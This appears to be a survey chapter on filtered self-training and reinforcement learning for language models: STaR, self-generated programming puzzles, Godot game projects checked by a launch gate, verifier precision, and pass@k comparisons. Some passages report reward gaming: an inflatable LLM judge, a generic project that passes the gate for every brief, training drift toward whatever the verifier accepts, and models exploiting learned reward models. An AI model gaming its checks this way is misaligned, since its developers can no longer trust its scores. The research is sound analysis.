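Developers who run a model's programs and train only on the ones that work still use the ordinary next-token loss. Running the programs adds outside information by determining which texts the model trains on. The best-known early version of this filtered self-training is *STaR*, the Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers began with GPT-J, a base model with six billion parameters, which wrote out reasoning and then an answer for each question. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the new model to write the data for the next round. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the resulting model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

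A question that the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the training data, so improvement ends once the model solves no new questions in a round. To get past this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had received no hint. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried the same method and found that it produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

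In each round, Singh and colleagues' own method, ReST-EM, samples many solutions to each problem, all from the previous round's model. For large networks, this takes less computation than standard reinforcement learning, which needs fresh samples after every update. The team applied ReST-EM to Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS collection.

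The PaLM 2 models improved more from their own checked solutions than from human-written ones. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, perhaps because the models were overfitting to a small set of problems. One remedy is to have the model write new problems as well as solutions, which a Microsoft and MIT team had already tried in 2022.

### Puzzles that check their own solutions

Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, used programming puzzles. A puzzle is a Python function that returns True when it receives a correct answer. Codex wrote this one:

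```python
def f(c: int):
    return c + 50000 == 174653
```

A solution is a second function, `g`, whose output satisfies the first. Here `g` can return 174653 − 50000, and running `f(g())` confirms the answer. A harder puzzle from Codex requires a palindrome that contains exactly 4,600 copies each of "Hello", "there" and "you!".

A puzzle is its own complete test, so every accepted solution is correct by definition, which isn't true of a problem with a separate test suite. But the puzzle itself may make little sense. One generated puzzle mixed up a triangle's perimeter and its side, and others left some of their inputs unused.

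The loop has four steps:

1. The model reads a random selection of human-written puzzles, without solutions, and continues the list with new ones. The researchers discard duplicates, invalid code and puzzles with trivial answers, such as whole numbers from −10 to 100. About half of the puzzles survive.
2. The model reads five worked examples and makes 128 attempts at each new puzzle.
3. A Python interpreter runs every attempt with a one-second time limit. The researchers keep up to eight correct solutions per puzzle, preferring the shortest.
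4. They fine-tune the model on the remaining pairs of puzzles and solutions, and the new model starts the next round.

The models came from GPT-Neo, an open family pretrained on English text and code. Unlike the six models in Apple's experiment, these were base models with no earlier post-training that could explain the results. The test set contained 228 human-written puzzles, and the table gives pass@100 for the largest model, which has 2.7 billion parameters.

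| Training data for GPT-Neo 2.7B | pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7.5 |
| 635 checked solutions to human-written puzzles | 10.5 |
| 1 million checked pairs from GPT-Neo 125M | 15.4 |
| 1 million checked pairs from GPT-Neo 1.3B | 18.9 |
| 1 million checked pairs from GPT-Neo 2.7B itself | 20.6 |
| 1 million unchecked pairs from Codex | 21.5 |
| 1 million checked pairs from Codex | 38.2 |

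GPT-Neo nearly tripled its score, from 7.5% to 20.6%, by training on its own checked puzzles, but it's less clear how much of the gain came from the checking. The team didn't train it on its own unchecked puzzles, so some of the gain may come from practice with the puzzle format. The only direct comparison of unchecked and checked data, 21.5% against 38.2%, used puzzles from Codex, a much stronger model that the team couldn't fine-tune. It shows that checking with the interpreter helps a lot when a small model learns from a bigger one. Checking also made the data easier, because longer puzzles were more likely to go unsolved and drop out.

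The data from the smallest model is better evidence that the interpreter helped. Training on that data doubled the score of a model more than twenty times larger, and the small model probably had little programming skill to pass on. Haluptzok and colleagues describe the larger model as learning from the smaller one's interaction with the interpreter, though format practice could explain part of this result too.

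*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) more directly compares training on a model's own judgments with training on correct answers, using logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Training on the model's own judgments helped, but the gains levelled off below those from correct answers. The gap nearly closed for one model, Gemma 12B, when it criticised and revised its solutions over several turns.

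Haluptzok and colleagues stopped after two rounds. The first, with 25,000 puzzle-solution pairs, brought a large gain, but the second, with a million, added little for the computation it took. They had asked for puzzles similar to the human-written ones because the test puzzles were of the same kind, and the filter removed any that the model couldn't solve. Nothing in the loop made the puzzles harder as the model improved. They suggested using reinforcement learning to improve the puzzles, as later self-play systems have done.

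### A launch test for game projects

Later rounds helped more in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a task where most first attempts fail. The model reads a one-paragraph brief and writes a complete project for Godot, an open-source game engine, including a configuration file, scenes, scripts and a recording of inputs that demonstrates the game. One invalid script or broken file reference can stop the whole game from running.

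The benchmark's official judge is a language model that looks at the running game. Its scores were easy to inflate. Replacing plain coloured rectangles with randomly chosen artwork raised the art score to 1.8 times the original, with no change to the code. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a mechanical check, a strict gate that runs the project briefly without a display and accepts it only if the engine exits normally and reports no parsing, loading or resource errors. For comparison, they also used a lenient gate that opens the project and quits, and ignores most such errors. Of 888 projects from the starting model, the lenient gate accepted 887 and the strict gate accepted 73.

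The researchers started with Qwen3-14B, which had already been through post-training, and fine-tuned it on 111 reference projects from ten families of games. In each round the current model made eight attempts at each of the 111 briefs. The researchers kept at most two clean projects per brief, added them to the reference projects, and retrained from the original Qwen model. They had 67 new projects for the first round, 123 for the second and 186 for the third. They tested each model on 25 briefs from four other families: horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter games.

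| Model | Clean launches (%) | Briefs with a clean launch in 32 attempts (%) | Launches and fits the brief (per 100 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8 | 84 | 5.0 |
| Round 1 | 13.6 | 88 | 7.4 |
| Round 2 | 30.9 | 100 | 12.4 |
| Round 3 | 42.2 | 100 | 14.4 |
| One round, lenient gate | 8.6 | 84 | – |
| One round, duplicated reference projects | 5.6 | 84 | – |

The last two rows are controls, each with the same number of added projects as round 1. With the lenient gate, 54 of the 67 projects were broken and the gain disappeared. Adding copies of reference projects instead of new ones made the model worse, so extra training on correct code doesn't explain the improvement. In another control, Zhou and colleagues took 67 clean projects from a later model, and one round of training on them brought the model to 22.4%. The later model's projects were better training data, even though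 all of them had passed the same gate.

Much of what the model learned was probably basic syntax, since all 815 projects that failed the strict gate at the start had a parsing error, usually in Godot's own scripting language. The researchers also used a separate judge, which was given only the brief and the code and played no part in training. The number of projects that launched and, according to this judge, did what the brief asked rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 attempts, so the gains went beyond what the gate tests.

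But the clean-launch rate rose faster. At the start, about 57% of the projects that launched also fitted the brief, and after three rounds only about 34% did. The third round added eleven clean launches per 100 attempts but only two that fitted the brief. The gate doesn't test whether a project fits the brief, so it doesn't favour projects that do. The researchers also wrote one generic project, with a few moving objects, and submitted it for all 25 briefs. It launched every time, and the judge rejected it every time. There is no sign that the trained model did anything like this, but the strict gate would have accepted it. These results are a practical case of what Yi and colleagues proved for linear regression, that repeated filtering moves a model towards whatever the verifier accepts.

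### What a wrong program in the training data costs

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of verifier precision more finely on APPS. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 solutions, after which it solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems in one attempt. They then built training sets of 1,300 of its own programs and varied the precision $\pi$, here the share of programs that passed every test. The problems, the reference solutions and the number of programs stayed the same. If $\Delta(\pi)$ is the gain in pass@1, the results fit

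$$\Delta(\pi)\approx\pi\,\Delta(1)$$

| Precision $\pi$ | Measured gain (points) | $\pi\,\Delta(1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 0.875 | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 0.75 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

These are averages over 23 training runs. The pattern held separately on 320 problems that the researchers added after fixing their analysis of the first 150.

A likely reason for the straight line is that next-token training pulls a model towards the proportions in its data. In the earlier example with two programs, retraining to convergence made the correct program exactly as common as it was among the accepted samples. If so, adding a wrong program would hurt the model by lowering the share of correct ones. In a follow-up test that supports this, training on 708 correct programs alone scored 1.27 points higher than training on the same 708 plus 236 wrong ones.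 When copies of the correct programs replaced the 236 wrong ones, the model did as well as with 944 correct programs.

Precision doesn't fully determine the gain, though. One set contained only programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all. Its precision was zero, so the formula predicts no gain, yet pass@1 rose by 2.1 points. A set of valid Python programs that failed for any reason, however badly, gave no gain and cut the share of problems solved within eight attempts from 41.5% to 38.3%. The model evidently learns something from nearly correct programs, so the harm from a false acceptance depends on how wrong the program is.

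False rejections did much less harm than false acceptances. The researchers took 48 attempts per problem, hid three quarters of the correct programs, and filled the training set from the rest. Pass@1 changed by −0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.74 to +0.63. When wrong programs instead made up a quarter of the training set, pass@1 fell by 1.58 points. Another correct program can replace one that is falsely rejected, whereas a false acceptance puts a mistake into the training data. But if a model solves a hard problem only once and the verifier rejects that solution, there is no other to replace it. The experiment excluded this case by keeping the number of programs for each problem fixed.

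Requiring programs to pass every test worked better with 8 attempts per problem than accepting partly correct programs did with 32, so more sampling didn't make up for a poor check. Going from 8 to 32 attempts added 1.62 points under the strict check, but with the partly correct programs the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

False rejections matter more in reinforcement learning, where a rejected program receives a negative weight. If all eight programs in a GRPO group are correct and the verifier is accurate, the group has no effect on training. If the verifier wrongly rejects one, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, which gives that correct program a weight of about −2.6. Zhou and colleagues trained models with each type of error at a rate of 25%. The models' attempts during training, scored by the accurate tests, earned an average reward of 0.61 with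 false rejections, 0.63 with false acceptances and 0.70 with no errors. The difference on held-out problems was in the same direction but too uncertain to be conclusive.

All of these figures rely on the APPS tests to identify correct programs, but incorrect programs can also pass. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *HARDTESTGEN* that 60% of the programs that pass are wrong. If that rate applied to the introductory problems here, a measured precision of 1 would correspond to a true precision of 0.4. The held-out scores also rely on APPS tests, so some of the measured gain could come from incorrect programs that pass.

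He and colleagues give an example of how this happens. The task is to add up the distances from every point in a tree to its root. A simple program that walks each path separately is fast enough on random trees, which are shallow, but far too slow on a tree that is one long chain. Their method has a language model write programs that generate large inputs and inputs designed to break flawed solutions. It then runs up to eight human-written solutions on these inputs to find the expected outputs, and keeps the tests on which the solutions agree. These tests were on average about 11 percentage points more precise than existing ones, and training with them improved the results of both filtered self-training and reinforcement learning. The better verifier depends on outside knowledge, because it uses correct solutions that people had already written.

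### Three rounds of compounding

Zhou and colleagues describe their game results as compounding, and over three rounds the evidence for this is good. The clean-launch rate started at 8.8% and, averaged over three random seeds, rose to 13.3%, 26.4% and 43.7%, so the gains grew each round, from 4.5 points to 13.1 and then 17.3. But a rate that can't exceed 100% often follows an S-shaped curve, with gains that grow until about the halfway point and then shrink. Because the third round ended at only 44%, we can't tell whether the gains would have kept growing. On the programming problems, the first round added about 5.3 points and the second added 2.6.

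The experiment also held several things fixed that open-ended improvement would have to change. The 111 reference projects stayed in the training data. Every round retrained the same original model on a growing collection of projects. The briefs came from the benchmark, and by the third round the accepted projects already covered 101 of the 111. The gate also stayed the same. Coverage of the test briefs reached 100% in the second round, so that measure could not improve further.

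Smaller models started lower but improved at a similar rate. Over three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model's clean-launch rate rose from 3.5% to 17.0%, nearly a fivefold increase, as with the 14-billion-parameter model. A 4-billion-parameter model went from 2.0% to 4.2% in the single round the researchers ran. Before any self-training, models from the Llama and Gemma families produced clean projects in 2.9% and 9.6% of attempts, so the loop would have material to start from outside the Qwen family, though the researchers didn't run full loops on those models.

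An appendix to the paper examines whether the trained model can do anything that the starting model couldn't. The starting model failed all 32 attempts at four of the 25 test briefs, while the final model produced 17, 25, 6 and 8 clean projects in 32 attempts at each. The researchers then gave the starting model 512 new attempts at each of the four briefs. It produced 15, 23, 3 and 5 clean projects, so it could already do all four before training. It needed 25 to 35 attempts to have the same chance of at least one success as the final model had in a single attempt. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training made success more frequent without giving the model new abilities.

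Since the starting model could already launch a project for every test brief, this benchmark couldn't have shown the model gaining the ability to complete new tasks. It was also poorly suited to showing the loss of that ability on other tasks. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) found such a loss in a similar experiment, which ran two rounds of STaR on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote short programs for transforming strings. An exact interpreter checked the programs on examples the model hadn't seen. On the easier of two test sets, pass@8 rose from 46.0% to 53.0%, but at 64 attempts the starting model solved 68.0% of the tasks and the trained model 61.5%. The same reversal appeared on the harder set and in all four repetitions of the training. The average gain in pass@8 also shrank between the first and second rounds, from 7.2 points to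 1.9 on the easier tasks and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones.

Strozzi's explanation is that training concentrates probability on fewer solutions per task, which makes solutions within reach more common but others too rare to find. His single-author study is small and covers one model and one artificial language. He also notes that an exact verifier may itself keep the model from solving new tasks, because it rewards only what the model can already produce. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, he trained each round only on that round's new programs, with no reference examples to preserve variety. Testing both recipes on the same tasks, including some that the starting model fails in thousands of attempts, would show whether reference examples prevent the loss and whether either recipe can extend what the model can solve.

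## The parity task: where reinforcement learning after pretraining makes the difference

The models in the game-project and string-program experiments had already learned from huge amounts of text, so nobody could say exactly what pretraining had taught them. In work first released in October 2025 and revised that December, Tsilivis and colleagues avoided this problem by using an artificial task and training small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch on data they fully controlled. Models trained only on next-token prediction still failed the task after more than ten million examples, but they solved it after a short period of reinforcement learning.

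### Multiplying fifty signs

The model reads a list of $d$ numbers, each randomly +1 or −1, and must output their product. The product is +1 if the list has an even number of −1s and −1 if it has an odd number, which is why computer scientists call this task parity.

Long training texts give the running product after each number, and short ones give only the answer. For the list +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the long text continues with +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, and the short text with −1. Both end with a stop marker. A fraction $p$ of the texts are long. This mixture is a simplified model of the internet, where careful demonstrations of a hard task probably exist but are much rarer than bare answers.

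Long texts are easy to learn from, because each new token is the previous one multiplied by the next number in the list. Short texts are extremely hard to learn from, because someone who knows 49 of the 50 signs still has only an even chance of guessing the product. A network that has learned part of the rule therefore predicts no better than one that has learned none of it, which gives gradient descent almost no signal. Researchers believe that standard networks need exponentially many examples to learn parity in one step. Memorising doesn't help either, since there are about $10^{15}$ different lists of 50 signs.

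Tsilivis and colleagues trained models with $d=50$ on 256 fresh texts per step for 50,000 steps, or 12.8 million texts in total. They tested the models mainly with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. With $p=0.75$, the model soon wrote long answers and got the products right. With $p=0.25$, it wrote one-token answers and was right about half the time, no better than chance. In a series of runs with $d=25$, the models went from failing to succeeding at about $p=1/3$.

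They then trained the failing models with reinforcement learning, using GRPO, STaR or REINFORCE, which applies the policy gradient directly. Some runs gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, and others only if every token was correct. Greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% after a tiny fraction of the samples used in pretraining, and the answers grew from one token to fifty. Most combinations of method and sampling temperature worked. The main exception was STaR with the final-answer reward at a high temperature, which made training unstable. The researchers attribute this to rewards being scarce and to STaR not giving negative weight to wrong answers.

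### Why the pretrained model stops after one token

The pretrained model had actually learned the long method. When the researchers sampled from it at a temperature of 1, it wrote a long answer with probability $p$, and that answer was correct. Otherwise it wrote a short guess, which was right half the time. Its accuracy was therefore

$$p\times1+(1-p)\times\tfrac12=\frac{1+p}{2}$$

or 62.5% for $p=0.25$. The measured accuracy matched this formula for all the mixtures.

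Greedy decoding hides this ability because of the first two tokens. A long text always begins with the first number in the list, $x_1$, because the running product after one number is that number. A short text begins with the full product, which a model that can't compute parity has to treat as equally likely to be $x_1$ or $-x_1$. The model therefore gives $x_1$ a probability of $p+(1-p)/2=(1+p)/2$, which is always more than half, so greedy decoding writes $x_1$.

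The model must now continue or stop. Either it is in a long text, which has probability $p$, or it is in a short text whose answer happened to be $x_1$, which has probability $(1-p)/2$. Dividing each by their total gives

$$P(\text{continue}\mid x_1)=\frac{2p}{1+p},\qquad P(\text{stop}\mid x_1)=\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

Continuing is more likely than stopping only if $2p>1-p$, which means $p>1/3$. With $p=0.25$, the model continues with probability 0.4 and stops with probability 0.6, so greedy decoding stops. Its answer is then the first number in the list, which equals the product half the time.

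So the model's probabilities accurately describe its training data, and part of the failure comes from the method used in the test to choose an answer from them. If developers forbade the stop marker at the second position, the same model should give the right product with no further training. A majority vote should also work. If the short guesses split evenly on every list, each sample is right with probability 0.625, and a vote over 101 samples would be right more than 99% of the time.

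Sharpening whole answers, by contrast, would make the long answer even less likely. It has probability 0.25, while the two possible short answers have 0.375 each, so the most probable answer is a guess. The long answer is more probable than either short one when $p>(1-p)/2$, which is the same threshold of 1/3.

### How keeping correct answers doubles the odds

Suppose the pretrained model with $p=0.25$ writes 1,000 answers. About 250 are long and all of these are right. The other 750 are short, and about 375 of them are right. Filtering leaves 625 answers, of which 40% are long. If the model then learns to match this mixture without getting any better at guessing, its new share of long answers is

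$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The odds of a long answer are $p'/(1-p')=2p/(1-p)$, exactly twice what they were. Repeating the calculation gives the following figures.

| Rounds of filtering | Odds, long to short | Share of long answers | Accuracy when sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 3 | 0.25 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 2 : 3 | 0.40 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 4 : 3 | 0.57 | 78.6 |
| 3 | 8 : 3 | 0.73 | 86.4 |

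Greedy accuracy jumps from 50% to 100% in the first round because the share of long answers passes 1/3, while sampled accuracy rises by only 7.5 points. A reader who saw only the greedy scores would think the model had suddenly learned a new skill.

The factor of two is the ratio of the success rates, 100% for long answers and 50% for short ones. In general, each round multiplies the odds of a long answer by this ratio. Answers get longer because long ones are more often correct and so make up more of what the model learns from, even though the reward doesn't directly depend on length.

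Because the odds of a long answer double each round, even a low starting share grows quickly. Greedy decoding switches to long answers once the odds pass 1 to 2, which takes more than $\log_2\frac{1-p}{2p}$ rounds, where $p$ is the starting share of long answers. That means six rounds if $p$ is 1% and nineteen if it is one in a million. But at one in a million, a round needs millions of samples just to find a few long answers.

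### What the theorems prove

Tsilivis and colleagues turn this calculation into a proof for a much simpler model, a chain of linear predictors with one for each output position. Their first theorem shows that, with high probability, the pretrained model writes long, correct answers about a share $p$ of the time, and its greedy answers are no better than chance if $p<1/3$. The second shows that the number of STaR rounds needed for perfect greedy answers grows only like $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$. The total number of training steps is polynomial in $d$ as long as $p$ isn't exponentially small, so $p$ can shrink like $1/d^2$ but not like $1/2^d$. The researchers describe this as the first theoretical separation between next-token prediction alone and next-token prediction followed by RL for models that write one token at a time.

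The proof uses the reward that checks every token, whereas the main experiment rewarded a correct final answer. The two rewards are equivalent in the idealised calculation because every long answer is entirely correct. They can differ with an imperfect model, since two mistakes in the running product cancel out and leave the right final answer. The theorem also assumes that the model restarts from zero each round, while in practice training continues from the previous round's model.

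A more important difference is that a linear predictor can't compute the product of several signs in one step, however long it trains, so the theorem's model is certain to fail on the short texts. A transformer could succeed, since Tsilivis and colleagues cite a known construction in which a shallow transformer computes parity for a list of any length. They attribute their transformers' failure to too few samples rather than too small a network. For transformers, the separation rests on the experiments and on the widely held belief that parity is hard to learn.

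The bounds are also very loose. One of them grows like $d^9$, which for $d=50$ is about $2\times10^{15}$, more than the number of possible lists. The theorem is useful for showing how the amount of training needed grows with $d$, but the small number of samples that RL needed at $d=50$ is an experimental finding.

### Starting reinforcement learning too early

The odds double only if the long answers are right. Early in pretraining, the model may have learned what a long answer looks like but not how to carry the running product through fifty steps. In some runs that switched to GRPO too early, the answers grew longer but the model never learned to give the right product.

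Rarer demonstrations require longer pretraining. With $p=0.1$, RL generally worked after 20,000 pretraining steps. With $p=0.05$, it was unreliable after 20,000 steps and succeeded more often after 50,000. The theorem gives a reason to expect this, since an error in the pretrained model's share of long answers can double in each round and so must start small compared with $p$.

The amount of pretraining before RL also affects which method the model ends up with. In another experiment, with $d=15$, 10% of the texts showed every step and another 10% skipped about half of them. The reward included a penalty for length. After 50,000 pretraining steps, the model had learned the shorter method, and RL made it accurate and brief. After 5,000 pretraining steps, it had learned only the full method, and the same penalty made RL fail.

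One result fits this account less well. When the researchers gave each step in the training texts a 10% chance of being wrong, the pretrained model's sampled answers seemed unrelated to the correct ones, yet some combinations of RL method and temperature still produced a model that solved the task. The researchers don't explain why. The correct token may still have been the most probable at each step, so sampling at a lower temperature could have produced enough correct chains to learn from.

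In the parity task, the model's own output becomes useful for training only after pretraining has made some of it reliable. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) examines how early RL can begin in language model training more generally.

### Changing the mixture without reinforcement learning

The proof shows that a round of STaR is equivalent to next-token prediction on the original kind of data with a larger share of long texts. RL therefore helps here by changing the data mixture, which developers could also change directly. If they included every long text twice, the share of long texts would rise from 0.25 to 0.40, the same as after one round of filtering. Discarding slightly more than a third of the short texts would also raise the share above 1/3. The successful pretraining runs with $p=0.75$ confirm that next-token prediction works with a better mixture.

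Texts that show only some of the steps can help too. In one run, 10% of the texts showed every step, 35% showed about half of them, and the rest gave only the answer. The model solved the task after pretraining alone, even though fully worked texts made up well under one third of the data.

The training data already contains the kind of information that the reward uses. Every short text pairs a list with its correct product, which is all that a final-answer check needs. In next-token prediction, the model has to produce that product in one step, and it learns almost nothing from trying. RL uses the same kind of information to grade answers that the model wrote by either method, and the grades show which method works. In this task, developers could filter the model's answers using only the products in the short texts.

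In the parity task, the better texts are easy to identify because they are the long ones. But to find useful demonstrations of each skill on the internet, developers would have to search billions of documents, and length is a poor guide. A reward automates this sorting, provided the model can already produce the better kind of answer and someone can check the results.

Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, give a different reason why RL can need less data than fine-tuning on a fixed dataset. They study cases where judging an answer is simpler than producing one. Developers can then train a simple judge on people's preferences, and RL has to search only among models whose answers score well with that judge. In the parity task, judging is no simpler than producing, because checking a product without a stored answer takes the same multiplication as computing it. The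 two explanations are compatible, and RL may benefit from both in practice.

### Short lists

Pretraining alone sometimes succeeds on short lists. With 11 or 12 signs, some models eventually gave correct one-token answers after many more steps. Tsilivis and colleagues compared how many samples models needed, with and without RL, to exceed 95% accuracy on lists of 6 to 12 signs. The advantage of adding RL seemed to grow exponentially with list length. This estimate is rough because only one of three pretraining runs at 12 signs succeeded within 100,000 steps, and the comparison excluded the other two.

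A model may also succeed on short lists partly by memorising them. There are only 2,048 possible lists of 11 signs, and each appears about 12,500 times during 100,000 training steps. The model could store the answers without learning a rule, but storing them would be impossible for lists of fifty signs.

### Multiplication and school mathematics

Multiplying long numbers is a harder test because it takes many dependent steps. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 808,000 multiplication problems. A share $p$ of the problems included the full working by the usual school method. When this share was small, greedy accuracy stayed near zero. In some runs, accuracy under sampling jumped to about $p$. The parity results would suggest this, since a short guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is almost never right.

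The threshold was close to 1/2 this time, probably because a short text opens with a special marker, so the first token determines which kind of answer follows and greedy decoding picks the more common kind. Filtering should also work much faster than for parity, because short guesses almost never pass the check. A single ideal round would leave almost only long answers.

GRPO quickly improved accuracy, from nearly 0% to nearly 100% in some cases. Tsilivis and colleagues describe this ability as almost absent during pretraining. That is true of the greedy answers, but a model that succeeds in a quarter of its samples would solve about 90% of the problems within eight attempts. With seven-digit numbers and $p=0.1$, none of the three models learned the long method from the worked examples, even after up to 38 hours of training, and RL also failed.

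The last experiments used Llama models that had already had ordinary pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter base model on half of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the reasoning removed from 95% of the solutions. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned on complete solutions. GRPO on the other half of the problems quickly closed the gap, even when it started after a single pass of fine-tuning, and the answers grew longer, as in the parity task.

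At the first update, most of the answers were short and wrong. In one group of 32 attempts, only one earned the full reward, and in it the model wrote that it "could not solve the problem" and then guessed the right number. About a hundred updates later, most answers to another problem contained full and correct reasoning. The training used few problems but a lot of computing. Each complete RL run, which continued well past the point where the gap closed, took 31 to 35 hours on eight processors, compared with 1.5 hours for the fine-tuning.

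After that, the Llama results go beyond what the parity model can explain. Accuracy kept rising above that of the model trained on complete solutions, and after thousands of updates the answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. RL succeeded from two of the checkpoints even when the fine-tuning data contained no reasoning. The researchers think the model was drawing on its original pretraining. They saw similar signs in some runs on MATH and suspect that Meta had already trained those Llama models heavily on that dataset.

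## What reinforcement learning adds to a base model's reasoning

It's hard to say what reinforcement learning (RL) adds to a base model because nobody can list everything the model already learned from ordinary text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a large gain from applying RL directly to a base model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base with the RL algorithm GRPO, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples.

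The reward came from fixed rules. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For a competitive programming problem, it ran the code on test cases. Answers that placed their reasoning between two markers earned a second reward, with equal weight. Nothing graded the reasoning itself. The team avoided learned reward models because it had seen models exploit them during long RL runs.

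Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting among several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers grew steadily longer, and it more often checked its work or tried a second approach. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so the team used extra stages of fine-tuning and RL to build the final DeepSeek-R1.

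Guo and colleagues present this as a model developing reasoning strategies that nobody taught it. Their appendix gives a more modest explanation. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it could already produce plausible solutions. RL could then pick out the good ones and make them more common. The rise in pass@1 fits both explanations. Researchers can't tell which is right without knowing whether the base model could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

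### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared smaller open models before and after RLVR, raising the number of attempts from one into the hundreds. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. The mathematics comparisons started from true base models, including three sizes of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

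The RL-trained models scored higher than the base models when given one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Even an RL model that began nearly 30 points ahead eventually fell behind. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the RL model solved.

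More training strengthened the pattern. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 gradually fell. Raising the RL model's temperature until its outputs varied as much as the base model's helped a little but didn't close the gap. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and each one's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. If RL only selects from what the base model can already do, models trained with these algorithms still often failed in one attempt at problems the base model could solve within 256.

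Yue and colleagues found the same trends in code. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems, and DeepCoder-14B, which they describe as the most powerful open coding model trained with RLVR. These results are weaker evidence about base models because neither training run started from one. The first started from a model already trained to follow instructions. DeepCoder started from a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which was already the product of one large RL run, so the comparison shows only what a further run added.

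Distillation trains a model by next-token prediction on a stronger model's answers. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved a clearly larger share of problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Next-token training can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve if the text contains something new, though here the text came from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained with RL.

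### What a crossing proves

Pass@k is an average over problems, so the base model's curve can cross the RL model's even if the RL model can still solve every problem the base model can. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.02. RL raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.002. With one attempt, the RL model leads by 45% to 16%. With eight attempts, the base model leads by 55% to 51%, and with 256 it leads by 99.7% to 70%.

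The RL model can still solve the second problem, but it needs about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of success, while the base model needs about 150. A crossing therefore shows that RL has made some correct answers rarer, but not that the model can no longer produce them.

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Educated guesses would do better, and a model whose answers vary more has more chances to guess right. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the successful attempts at problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 such problems had at least one attempt with correct reasoning, as did 23 of the RL model's 25. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were five of six clear cases for the base model and four of six for the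 RL model. Luck doesn't seem to explain most of the base model's solutions, but the AIME sample is tiny. Guessing matters less in code because a random program almost never passes a test suite, though tests may accept an incorrect program.

Someone also has to find the correct answer among the 256 attempts. A person with a mathematics problem and no answer key can't do this, so for most users the RL model is better. Developers who train a model on its own output have a verifier and can make many attempts at each training problem. They can use the base model's rare successes as training data, so losing those successes is a real disadvantage. The number of attempts still needs a limit because, as Yue and colleagues point out, random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution to any problem.

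Yue and colleagues also claim that all of the RL model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss over an answer. Under the base model, the RL model's answers had low perplexity, similar to that of the base model's own most typical answers. But this test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. In a long answer, a few unlikely but decisive tokens may also barely change the average. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.001 instead of nearly 1, the perplexity rises by only 0.7%, but the answer becomes 1,000 times less likely.

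### Longer training and better steps

One objection to these results is that the RL runs were too short. The smaller coding model trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of prolonged training, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that longer, carefully controlled RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve. But Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 fell with more training in their experiment, so duration can't be enough by itself. They left open whether a much larger run would eventually overtake the base model.

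Another reply is that RL can help a model solve long problems by making it more reliable at each step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four artificial algebra systems, presented as coded navigation, a cipher machine, knitting instructions and moves of a Rubik's cube. In the cipher system, combining A, C, Z with B, B, C means adding the positions of the letters, which gives B, D, B. They trained models with GRPO on 12,800 single operations and no chains, then tested them on 800 problems that chained two to five operations.

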